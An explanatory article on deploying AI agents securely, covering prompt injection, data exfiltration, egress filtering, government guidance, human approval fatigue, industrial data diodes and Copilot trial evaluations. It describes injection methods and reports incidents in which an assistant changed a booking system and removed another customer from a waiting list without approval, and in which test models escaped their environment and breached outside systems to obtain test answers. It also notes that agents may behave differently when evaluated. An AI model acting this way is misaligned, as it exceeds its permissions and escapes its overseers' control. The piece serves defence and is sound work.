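# Limiting where AI models are exposed in secure systems and filtering their outbound traffic

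## What an exposed model is, and why its outbound traffic matters

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Many companies and government bodies now connect such models to their mailboxes, records and internal software. When the model can also choose and take actions through software tools, such as searching a database or sending a message, engineers call the whole system an agent. An agent reads a lot of text that its owner did not write. Some of that text may contain an attacker's instructions, and no developer can yet guarantee that a model will ignore them.

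Security engineers therefore plan for the model following the wrong instructions, and they limit the damage in two ways. They connect the model only to verifiable workflows, which are bounded tasks with measurable benefits and output that people can check against a known standard. They also filter egress, the traffic leaving a system or network, so that a misdirected agent cannot send data wherever an attacker chooses.

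Suppose a government agency that pays disability benefits wants a model to summarise incoming letters and look up the case file that each letter concerns. Before deciding whether this is safe, its engineers would write down everything the model touches:

- The model reads letters, emails and attachments. Anyone can send one.
- It can retrieve case files, which hold names, addresses, medical reports and bank details.
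- It can trigger a search in the case system and add a summary to the file. Depending on the design, it may also draft a reply or change the status of a case.
- Traffic can leave in a reply, or in a web request from one of the agent's tools. There are less obvious routes too. If a summary contains a link to an image, the caseworker's browser may fetch that image from an outside server, and the web address in the request can carry data.

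The list describes the model's exposure, which consists of the text it reads, the data it can retrieve and the actions it can trigger. It also shows the attack surface, the set of all points where an attacker can put something into a system, change its behaviour or take something out. Small additions can enlarge that surface more than they seem to. If the agency later gives its agent a web search tool to check addresses, the pages the agent finds can bring in hostile text, and the search terms it sends can carry data out.

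Least privilege, an old rule of computer security, helps here. Each component should get only the access its task needs. An agent that summarises letters doesn't need to delete case files, so it should have no tool for deleting them.

### Instructions inside the data

Prompt injection is text that a model is given as material to process but follows as an instruction. It is "indirect" when it arrives in something the model processes, such as an email, a web page or a file, so the attacker doesn't need access to the AI system. A claimant who hides an instruction in white text in a letter to the agency is attempting an indirect injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he named the problem after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

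The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's adviser on computer security, thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection has become dangerous. In December 2025 David C, one of its technical directors, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the user's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and any outside text, such as a stranger's letter, as one sequence and predicts the next fragment from all of it.

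Developers can defend against prompt injection by training a model to prioritize its instructions, marking untrusted passages, or scanning for suspicious phrases. David C argues that each of these techniques tries to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't have one. He is especially wary of blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly. He accepts that some of the other techniques make attacks harder, but he doesn't expect a complete fix, and he advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

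He instead proposes a comparison with a confused deputy, a component with legitimate privileges that a less privileged party tricks into misusing them. The agency's agent fits this description well, because it has the right to open other people's case files and the letter writer does not. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so its owners can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, but some risk will remain. If the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

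Engineers should therefore assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model can directly use every tool the model can call, and should consider the worst outcome that could follow. They should rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that constrains actions whatever the model outputs. They should also log what the agent does, since attackers usually need several tries and failed tool calls may reveal an attack early.

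David C adopts a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, the rule says, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This is stricter than least privilege. Matching letters to case files arguably requires searching the whole archive, so least privilege might permit that search. A member of the public cannot search the archive, so under the NCSC's rule the agent should not be able to either while it is reading that person's letter. The agency could still let the agent open the writer's own file if something other than the model has established who the writer is. This is less convenient than what the agency asked for, but it rules out the worst outcome, in which one letter gives access to everyone's records.

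### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison's essay covers one kind of harm, exfiltration, which means moving data out to someone not entitled to it. He argues that an agent is vulnerable when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker then only needs to place instructions where the agent will read them. The agent follows them, fetching the private data and sending it out with permissions it already has.

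The theft needs all three, so removing any one of them prevents it. The agency could have the model summarise letters without access to case files, so that a hostile letter could expose nothing but its own contents. Or it could let staff question the case files through a model that never sees incoming mail. This second design is weaker because case files contain many old letters, and an instruction planted in one of them would still work. If the agency wants the model to see letters and files together, it has to stop the model from sending data out.

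Restricting the workflow removes the private data or the untrusted text. Egress filtering limits where the model can send data, by allowing or blocking outbound traffic under rules enforced outside the model. In the simplest version, an administrator lists the permitted destinations and the network blocks all others, though working filters combine several layers. Because the filter's decision does not depend on whether the model has recognised the attack, an agent that fully accepts a malicious instruction still cannot reach a server that is off the list.

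Vendors' behaviour suggests that outbound traffic is the practical place to intervene. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft between 2023 and mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Almost all the vendors fixed the problem promptly, usually by locking down the route by which data left, without making the model immune.

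Closing every route is harder than closing the one a researcher has reported. Willison considers the routes almost limitless, since any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click can send data out. A single tool may also meet all three conditions. His example is a connector for GitHub, the code-sharing site, which could read public comments that anyone can post, open private code and publish proposed changes. Vendors offer little help to users who combine such tools into their own agents, because no vendor controls the combination.

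### How well models now resist

All this would matter less if models could reliably ignore injected text. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich, Northeastern University and elsewhere put 12 published defences through a demanding test in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025). Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had generally tested against a fixed collection of old attacks or against automated attacks that took no account of the defence.

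Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. A program repeatedly proposes an attack, scores the result, and uses the score to propose a better one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two defences that rearranged or marked the prompt had let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For a model specially trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of the four detectors, which are separate models that screen text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 human participants, who collectively beat the defences in every scenario.

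These results apply to determined attackers. The researchers assumed ample computing power, and in some tests they gave the attacking program the detector's confidence score, which an outsider would not normally see. They still regard detectors as useful against unsophisticated attacks, but their study undermines the habit of treating a low score on a fixed test as proof of safety.

Models have improved much since then. In late 2025 the security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which did better than its rivals. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, while ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time and a hundred attempts 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would almost certainly succeed, so the 63% figure suggests that some scenarios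 withstand repeated attacks while others fail quickly.

By mid-2026, the success rates of prompt injection attacks were much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, and that none succeeded across 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser.

The models of autumn 2026 continue the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's internal test, up from 96.23%. On 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan collected from contests earlier in the year, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one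 model, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust to date on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the document.

Those figures come from the companies that sell the models. *FrontierBreach*, a comparison by the security vendor PromptArmor, comes from a company with the opposite interest. It embeds attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and gives the attacker five attempts. Its leaderboard from late 2026 puts the attack success rate at 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error for Astra and Fable overlap, so their order means little. Attacks succeeded far more often against some other models, with rates of 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and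 91.4% for Grok 4.5. An agency cannot always choose the most resistant models, because procurement rules or a need to run the model on its own machines may exclude them.

A single model's resistance also varies with the setting it works in. VentureBeat compared two of Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Newer models would presumably do better in both settings, but the gap is a good argument for treating exposure as a design choice, because the organisation decides which setting the model works in.

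This progress helps the benefits agency but doesn't protect it enough. The test used a fixed collection of 1,810 attacks, which is the kind of test Nasr and colleagues warned about, and a patient attacker can adapt. The agency also can't limit the number of attempts, because anyone may write to it as often as they like. Willison objected to filters that catch 95% of attacks because 95% is a failing grade in web security. That objection is weaker now that the best models score well above 95% on many tests, but one successful attack among thousands of letters could still leak the whole archive if nothing else prevents it.

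Data can also leave without any attacker. OpenAI tested Astra for unintended results in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Even with a policy on when the model should ask the user for approval, data went where it should not have gone in 4.5% of the relevant tests. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so this figure does not estimate the everyday error rate. An outbound filter would catch some of these mistakes too, because it works the same way whatever the reason the data is leaving.

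### What an outbound filter cannot stop

Much of the harm from an exposed model happens without any data leaving the network. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs against a job description. A candidate hides text in a CV that causes the model to recommend an interview, and the recruiter gets a wrong answer even though no data has been sent out. The agency has the same problem if text in a letter causes the model to summarise it wrongly, so that a caseworker reads about a medical report the claimant never enclosed.

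Egress filtering also can't prevent damage inside the system. Nasr and colleagues list deleting and altering files among the aims of prompt injection, along with stealing private data, and some of Gray Swan's attacks on Astra tried to destroy data or make unauthorised payments. An agent that can close cases can close the wrong ones using only internal tools. A fraudulent payment does leave the network, but it goes to the agency's usual payment service, which any workable allowlist has to include.

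To guard against these harms, the agency has to limit what the model can trigger and check what it produces. It can withhold the tool that changes a case's status and require a person to approve each payment. It can also have caseworkers compare summaries with the original letters, though this takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

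## Which tasks to give an agent: official guidance for government and critical infrastructure

In May 2026 six government cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint advice on which tasks organisations should give agents and how much access to allow them. The six include the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), which hosts the advice on its website, and the NCSC, which expects no complete fix for prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* concerns systems that act, and lists as further reading an earlier joint guide from the US National Security Agency, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024). The agencies advise that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume an agent may behave unexpectedly and should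 put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

### Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks

The central rule is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The agencies add that nobody should give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

Read literally, this rules out the benefits agency's plan. Claimants' letters contain medical details and bank account numbers, so even an agent that only summarised them would be doing a sensitive task. The agency could still use an agent on material without personal data, for example to check its public leaflets against the current regulations. Yet much of the guidance deals with high-impact actions and privileged credentials, which an agent on low-risk work would hardly need, presumably because some organisations are expected to go further than the rule allows.

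Before choosing an agent, organisations should consider other ways of handling a repetitive task, including cutting back or dropping low-value processes. If the benefits agency's caseworkers write summaries that nobody reads, they can stop writing them. If they mainly need to know which case a letter belongs to, the agency could print a barcode on its reply forms and use a barcode reader, which doesn't follow instructions hidden in a letter.

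The agencies give no threshold for "low-risk". Their closest approach to a test is advice to class an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. By these criteria, adding a summary to a case file carries fairly little risk because a caseworker can delete it, although a wrong summary may influence a decision first. Stopping a payment is riskier, since the claimant may miss the rent before anyone restores it. Nobody can recall an email sent to an outside address. The criteria rank these actions sensibly, but without a threshold, two organisations could both follow the guidance carefully and draw the line in different places.

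An incident in Australia suggests that the organisation should classify the risk of each action an agent can take, rather than the risk of the errand as a whole. On 11 August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued a notice about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system, without approval, to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not undo. ASD responded by advising individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Most people would already have put booking a gym class in that category, and the harm came from what the agent was able to do inside the booking system.

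### The procurement agent

ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate the danger of excessive privileges with a fictional organisation that lets an agent run its procurement. In the example, an attacker changes contracts and approves payments. The agencies describe their recommended measures separately, but most steps in the attack clearly correspond to one of those measures.

| Step in the scenario | Measure that would have stopped or limited it |
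|---|---|
| The organisation lets an agent manage procurement approvals and supplier emails on its own. | The low-risk rule: approving payments has a high impact, so a person should do it. |
| To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. | Least privilege, with separate agents for reading documents and for acting on them. |
| It evaluates the agent's permissions only at launch. | A central check of identity and permission at every request. |
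| Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. | Authentication between agents, and checks on each output before another agent relies on it. |
| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow. | An allowlist of tools and versions that the organisation regularly verifies. |
| Using the agent's privileges, the attacker modifies contracts and approves payments. | Human approval for high-impact actions, and credentials that the agent receives only when it needs them. |
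| The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection. | Records of every tool call, and independent monitoring for unusual behaviour. |

These measures differ a lot in strength. The tool allowlist, which names the tools an agent may use, would almost certainly have included the compromised tool, because the organisation had chosen that tool itself. The allowlist helps only if it names particular versions and someone notices that the new version is bad. It works better against another problem the agencies raise, in which an agent looks for a tool and picks a malicious one because its description is persuasive.

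Narrow privileges would have helped the most. If the compromised tool had belonged to an agent that could only read supplier emails, the attacker could only have read those emails, even if nobody had spotted the attack. The logging measures come last because they limit how long the fraud lasts but don't prevent the first payment. The logs also need to record which tool or user each request came from, because a log that records only which agent acted would show the procurement agent doing its normal work.

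The agencies also recommend phased deployment, in which an agent starts with little access and gains more as the organisation comes to understand it. The benefits agency might begin with invented letters in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted files and network access. It could then let the agent read real letters without any case files, and add a search tool later. Permissions also build up gradually in what the agencies call scope creep, but in phased deployment the organisation evaluates the agent before each expansion and removes access after a failure.

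A successful pilot is better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about attacks, because there may have been no attacker during the pilot. The agencies warn that agents may also behave differently when someone is evaluating them. The decision to expand access should therefore also depend on how the agent handles attacks by the organisation's own testers, and on the worst it could do with the new permission.

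Isolation limits the damage when that judgement is wrong. The agencies advise organisations to keep high-risk agents in separate domains and to deny agents write access to their own logs. Isolation can also fail. ASD reported in a notice on 24 July 2026 that several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, left their intended environment while OpenAI was measuring their maximum hacking ability. They did so to obtain the solution to the test. They reached the internet partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work.

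OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the incident isn't evidence of what a deployed agent would ordinarily do. It still shows that the software enforcing a boundary is part of the attack surface, and that a capable model may find a flaw in it without any outside attacker. ASD afterwards gave much the same advice as in May, that organisations should start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, isolate their agents, keep approval points for higher-risk actions and extend autonomy only as confidence grows.

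### Asking a person to approve

The May guidance recommends that a person approve any high-impact action before the agent takes it. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval, because an agent that has accepted a malicious instruction may also judge the resulting action to be harmless. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

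The guidance gives system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress as examples of actions that should require human approval because errors can have serious consequences. It also recommends data loss prevention, which means inspecting outgoing content for secrets or sensitive patterns. But it doesn't set out an allowlist policy for outbound traffic, so each organisation must decide which destinations to permit and how to handle the rest. If an organisation relied on approval alone, someone would have to review every connection the agent tried to make, and an agent may make dozens when researching a single question on the web.

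The obvious objection to human approval is that people who receive many requests stop reading them, and the evidence for this is now fairly strong. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about its coding agent, reports the largest test. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests.

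Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake. Still, other researchers have found related behaviour. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for public software projects over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments on the code fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last. The AI tools may have improved over that time, which would make some of the extra trust reasonable, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient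 about everything. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners say they click through familiar requests and sometimes skip the review when short of time.

Even a reviewer who is not fatigued may lack the information needed to refuse a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer cannot tell from the request that the file contains the rows the user wanted to withhold.

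The researchers tested four kinds of approval screen on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
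| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the range of estimates included no effect. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were probably also more alert than they would be at work, where far fewer than half of all requests are attacks.

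Better screens also take longer to read. Suppose the benefits agency receives 2,000 letters a day and its agent asks for approval twice per letter. At 33 seconds a decision, reading the requests properly would take about 37 hours a day, which is full-time work for five people. The work would also be repetitive, of the kind in which attention declines.

### Asking less often

The most convincing reply to this objection is to require approval only for rare and serious actions and let fixed rules settle the rest. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA's security testers, recommends a short list of permitted network destinations, which reduces the number of requests people see, and a company-wide list of prohibited actions that no user's approval can override. For anything on neither list, the agent must ask every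 time, because an attacker could reuse a remembered permission that someone had granted for a good reason.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants wrote their own permission rules in advance and others approved actions one at a time. In its initial sample of 94 people, the self-written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach by the agent than individual approval did. Participants who approved actions individually still allowed 40.3% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The result supports the agencies' view that designers or operators should set the approval points, but the experiment didn't test how well professional security staff would write the rules.

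Organisations can also change who approves an agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks and having someone who doesn't benefit from the output approve it. A procurement manager waiting for a delivery, for example, is a poor choice to approve the payment that releases it. Yu and colleagues suggest a second inspection whenever one reviewer has approved a long run of changes. These ideas are sensible, though neither work shows that they reduce unsafe approvals.

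Anthropic has gone further and replaced most approval requests with a classifier, a separate program that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Claude Code began using it by default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and in October the company announced its extension to most Claude apps. In the company's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the human testers, and its performance didn't decline over a session. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then attacked it with synthetic cases. The classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it in response.

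Whether this satisfies the six agencies is debatable. Designers still choose what the classifier should block, but a model decides whether an action falls into that category, and Nasr and colleagues showed that models that screen for attacks can do badly against an attacker who adapts. For routine coding, the classifier is probably safer than review by a tired person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, so its position on the most serious actions is close to the agencies'.

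Some of Anthropic's data suggests that people can still be useful reviewers. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Many of those rejections must concern taste or efficiency rather than security, but they show that people read what they are asked to approve when the question is larger and comes up less often.

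Human approval is still not a good defence against data theft. The benefits agency could reasonably ask a caseworker to approve a change to someone's payments, because the caseworker understands the change and can compare it with the letter. But the same caseworker has very little basis for judging a request to connect to an unfamiliar web address, and a network rule can refuse it automatically.

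### Staff who go around the rules

Narrow rules may also lead staff to use unapproved tools. If the benefits agency bars its agent from reading claimants' letters, a caseworker with a backlog might paste a letter into a personal chatbot account. The agency would then have the exposure it had tried to avoid, without any logs or filters.

The best available figures are for a closely related behaviour, people loosening the safeguards in a tool they are allowed to use. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because repeated requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permissions entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports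 of problems with agents and files, and finds that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

These figures make the objection plausible because they show that people remove safeguards that slow them down. They don't show how many people would switch to a forbidden tool, which is a bigger step than changing a setting and could get someone fired. Software developers also have more freedom to configure their tools than most caseworkers do.

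An organisation can answer part of the objection with rules that individual users cannot switch off, such as NVIDIA's company-wide prohibitions. Those rules cover only the machines that the organisation controls, and a caseworker can still photograph a letter with a personal phone, so the organisation also has to give staff a permitted way to do the work. ASD's July notice encourages organisations to keep exploring and adopting AI within limits, and phased deployment lets them offer a modest tool early. The advice to drop low-value processes also helps, because it removes tasks on which staff might be tempted to take shortcuts.

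### Industrial control networks

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as the pumps in a waterworks or the turbines in a power station. A wrong command there can injure people. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The nine include all six agencies that later wrote the guidance on agents.

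The nine agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. The principles sort AI uses by a standard model of industrial networks, which runs from level 0 (sensors and motors) to levels 4 and 5 (business systems). Smaller predictive models, such as those trained to recognise a failing bearing, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they can work on data exported from the plant.

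The plant therefore has to send data to the model without giving the model a way back in. The agencies recommend a push-based design, in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no persistent access to the plant's network. The UK NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, general advice from January 2026 that isn't specific to AI, describes the necessary parts. For a model that predicts when a generator will need repair, the arrangement would work like this:

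1. Sensors on the generator send their readings to a historian, a database inside the plant that stores measurements over time.
2. The plant copies the readings to a second historian in a buffer network between the plant and the offices. The transfer runs in one direction, and the plant accepts no incoming connections from the office side.
3. The model queries the second historian. It has no connection to the first one, or to anything else in the plant.
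4. The model sends a recommendation to the maintenance staff. If they agree with it, they schedule the repair through the plant's normal procedure for changes.

An attacker who took complete control of the model could give the staff bad advice but could not send the generator a command. The model can affect the plant only through a person, who can compare its recommendation with other evidence. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other instruments and their own senses. They also want false alarms to be rare, because maintenance staff can tire of warnings just as programmers tire of permission requests.

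The reliability of a one-way data flow depends on what enforces it. If the plant opens an ordinary network connection to the outside, replies come back over the same connection, and a flaw in the software that handles those replies could let an attacker in. Engineers can instead use a protocol that expects no reply and block return traffic, but someone may later misconfigure the network. For high-risk sites, the UK NCSC suggests a data diode, a hardware device that physically lets data pass in only one direction, so a configuration error cannot reverse the flow.

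A diode has drawbacks. The trade body techUK (2024) says that reliable delivery normally depends on a back channel, which the receiver uses to confirm what has arrived. A diode has no back channel, so the sender cannot know that a reading has gone missing. A diode also controls only the direction of the data and doesn't check the content. The NCSC warns against installing two diodes, one each way, with software on the trusted side to coordinate them, because this restores two-way communication and exposes that software to untrusted content.

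The diode in this example protects the plant from the model but does not keep data confidential once it has left the plant. Network diagrams and equipment inventories are valuable to anyone planning an attack, so the business side still needs egress controls. CISA and its partners recommend recording which machine and which user sends data out, and inspecting the model's inputs and outputs.

The benefits agency has the opposite problem, since it mainly needs to stop data from leaving. In principle it could point a diode the other way, so that letters entered an isolated network and nothing came out. The NCSC suggests a similar arrangement for importing hard-to-inspect material into isolated networks. Caseworkers would have to read the summaries inside the isolated network and write their replies somewhere else, which may be too inconvenient for an office that answers letters all day.

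One-way flow also makes it easier to run the plant without AI. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports that ASD has set essential services a target of being able to operate for three months while disconnected from other systems and the internet. A plant that only sends data to its model loses some maintenance advice when it disconnects, while one that lets a model adjust its controls has to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. CISA and its partners require that fallback for any process that uses AI, and they advise limiting active control by AI without a person involved, since problems can escalate before the operators notice them.

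The principles are more specific than the May guidance about when a model is worth having. Under the principles, operators should first ask whether an established technology already meets the need. In a fictional assessment of the generator project, the model has to detect potential failures 30 days in advance, reduce downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%, and the data collection may not use more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. If the operator writes down targets like these before the project starts, it can tell later whether the model's benefits justify connecting it to the plant's data.

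## Checking that a workflow is worth the exposure: the British government's Copilot trials

The plant operator in that example can compare downtime and maintenance costs before and after it connects the model. Office work is harder to measure, as the British government found when it tried Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024. Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Excel and Teams, where it drafts text, summarises meetings and answers questions using the mail and files its user can open. That is a lot of exposure, so a department needs to know what benefits Copilot brings.

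The larger trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024 and gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 government bodies. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), published in June, reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), published in August, covers 1,000 licences over almost the same three months. The department found no robust evidence that time savings were improving productivity. It was one of the 12 bodies in the larger trial, so the two evaluations probably cover some of the same people.

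Both trials relied mainly on what users reported. The Government Digital Service surveyed users towards the end of the trial and received 7,115 replies. Each person chose a range for the average time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts took the middle of each range and counted the top range as 60 minutes. The reported savings were 24 minutes for drafting documents, 19 for creating presentations and 9 for communication tasks such as scheduling meetings.

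The trial had no comparison group, though the government called its approach a "robust methodology" in a statement to the UK Parliament (2025). The people who replied also seem to have been keener on Copilot than the average licence holder. Only 2% of them had never used it, while around 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days.

The Department for Business and Trade asked its licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and 300 usable diaries described 1,424 tasks. For each task, people recorded how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the output, and whether they would otherwise have done the task at all. If they had discarded the output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time spent on the task as lost. This adjustment turned an average saving of 1.5 hours on generating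 images into a loss of half an hour. Drafting written documents saved the most time after the adjustment, at 1.3 hours, down from 1.5.

The two evaluations' time figures are close, although their headlines seem to conflict. Multiplying the department's adjusted averages by the number of tasks in the diaries gives about two hours a week per person, or roughly 25 minutes a working day. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the department warns against comparing its findings with those of other departments. The evaluations differ mainly over what the savings led to. Six colleagues without licences told the department they had not noticed any improvement in the productivity of those who had them. The department also says that productivity was not a key aim and that it collected little data on it, so its finding is weak evidence that productivity stayed the same.

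### Why reported time and observed work disagree

The department's researchers also watched 11 people do short fictional tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Saving in the diaries, before and after adjustment | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
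|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 120 minutes, then 36 | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Presentations | 48 minutes, then 0 | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports or research | 96 minutes, then 48 | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 minutes, then 12 | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

Each group had two or three people, so any of these rows could reflect who happened to be good at Excel. The department treats these results as a supplement to the diaries, and they are more useful for showing how the two kinds of evidence differ.

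Diary keepers reported that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but the Copilot users who were observed doing it were slower and less accurate. The reported saving is the difference between the time a diary keeper remembers spending with Copilot and a guess at how long the analysis would have taken without it.

In the presentation task, Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner but produced much less accurate slides. The colleague who receives the slides may have to find and fix the errors, so the author can honestly report saving time while the office as a whole loses it. Checking can also use up the time the author saved. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*, from an Australian government trial, report that verifying and editing Copilot's output cancelled some of the gains, and that up to 7% of participants said it added time.

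Even when Copilot does save time, users may not spend it on more work. Some British users said they spent the time on strategy, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. A walk may benefit the user, but that benefit is hard to weigh against the risk of a data breach. The Government Digital Service could not establish how people in the larger trial used the time they saved.

Software records avoid some of the guesswork. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months, half of them randomly assigned to receive Copilot. Those who received it spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, or about 16 minutes a day, and regular users saved more. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), on the same experiment, reports that people with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as those without it, so they were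 not saving time by ignoring mail.

Time in meetings did not change significantly, even though people used Copilot most in meetings. Microsoft employs several of the researchers, but random assignment and automatic records make the study stronger evidence than any of the government surveys. The records didn't include the content of anyone's work, so Dillon and colleagues could show that people spent their time differently but couldn't measure whether they produced more or better work.

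### Evaluations from 2026

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, published the most useful new evaluation in January 2026. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* compares 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 staff who had no licence, and estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

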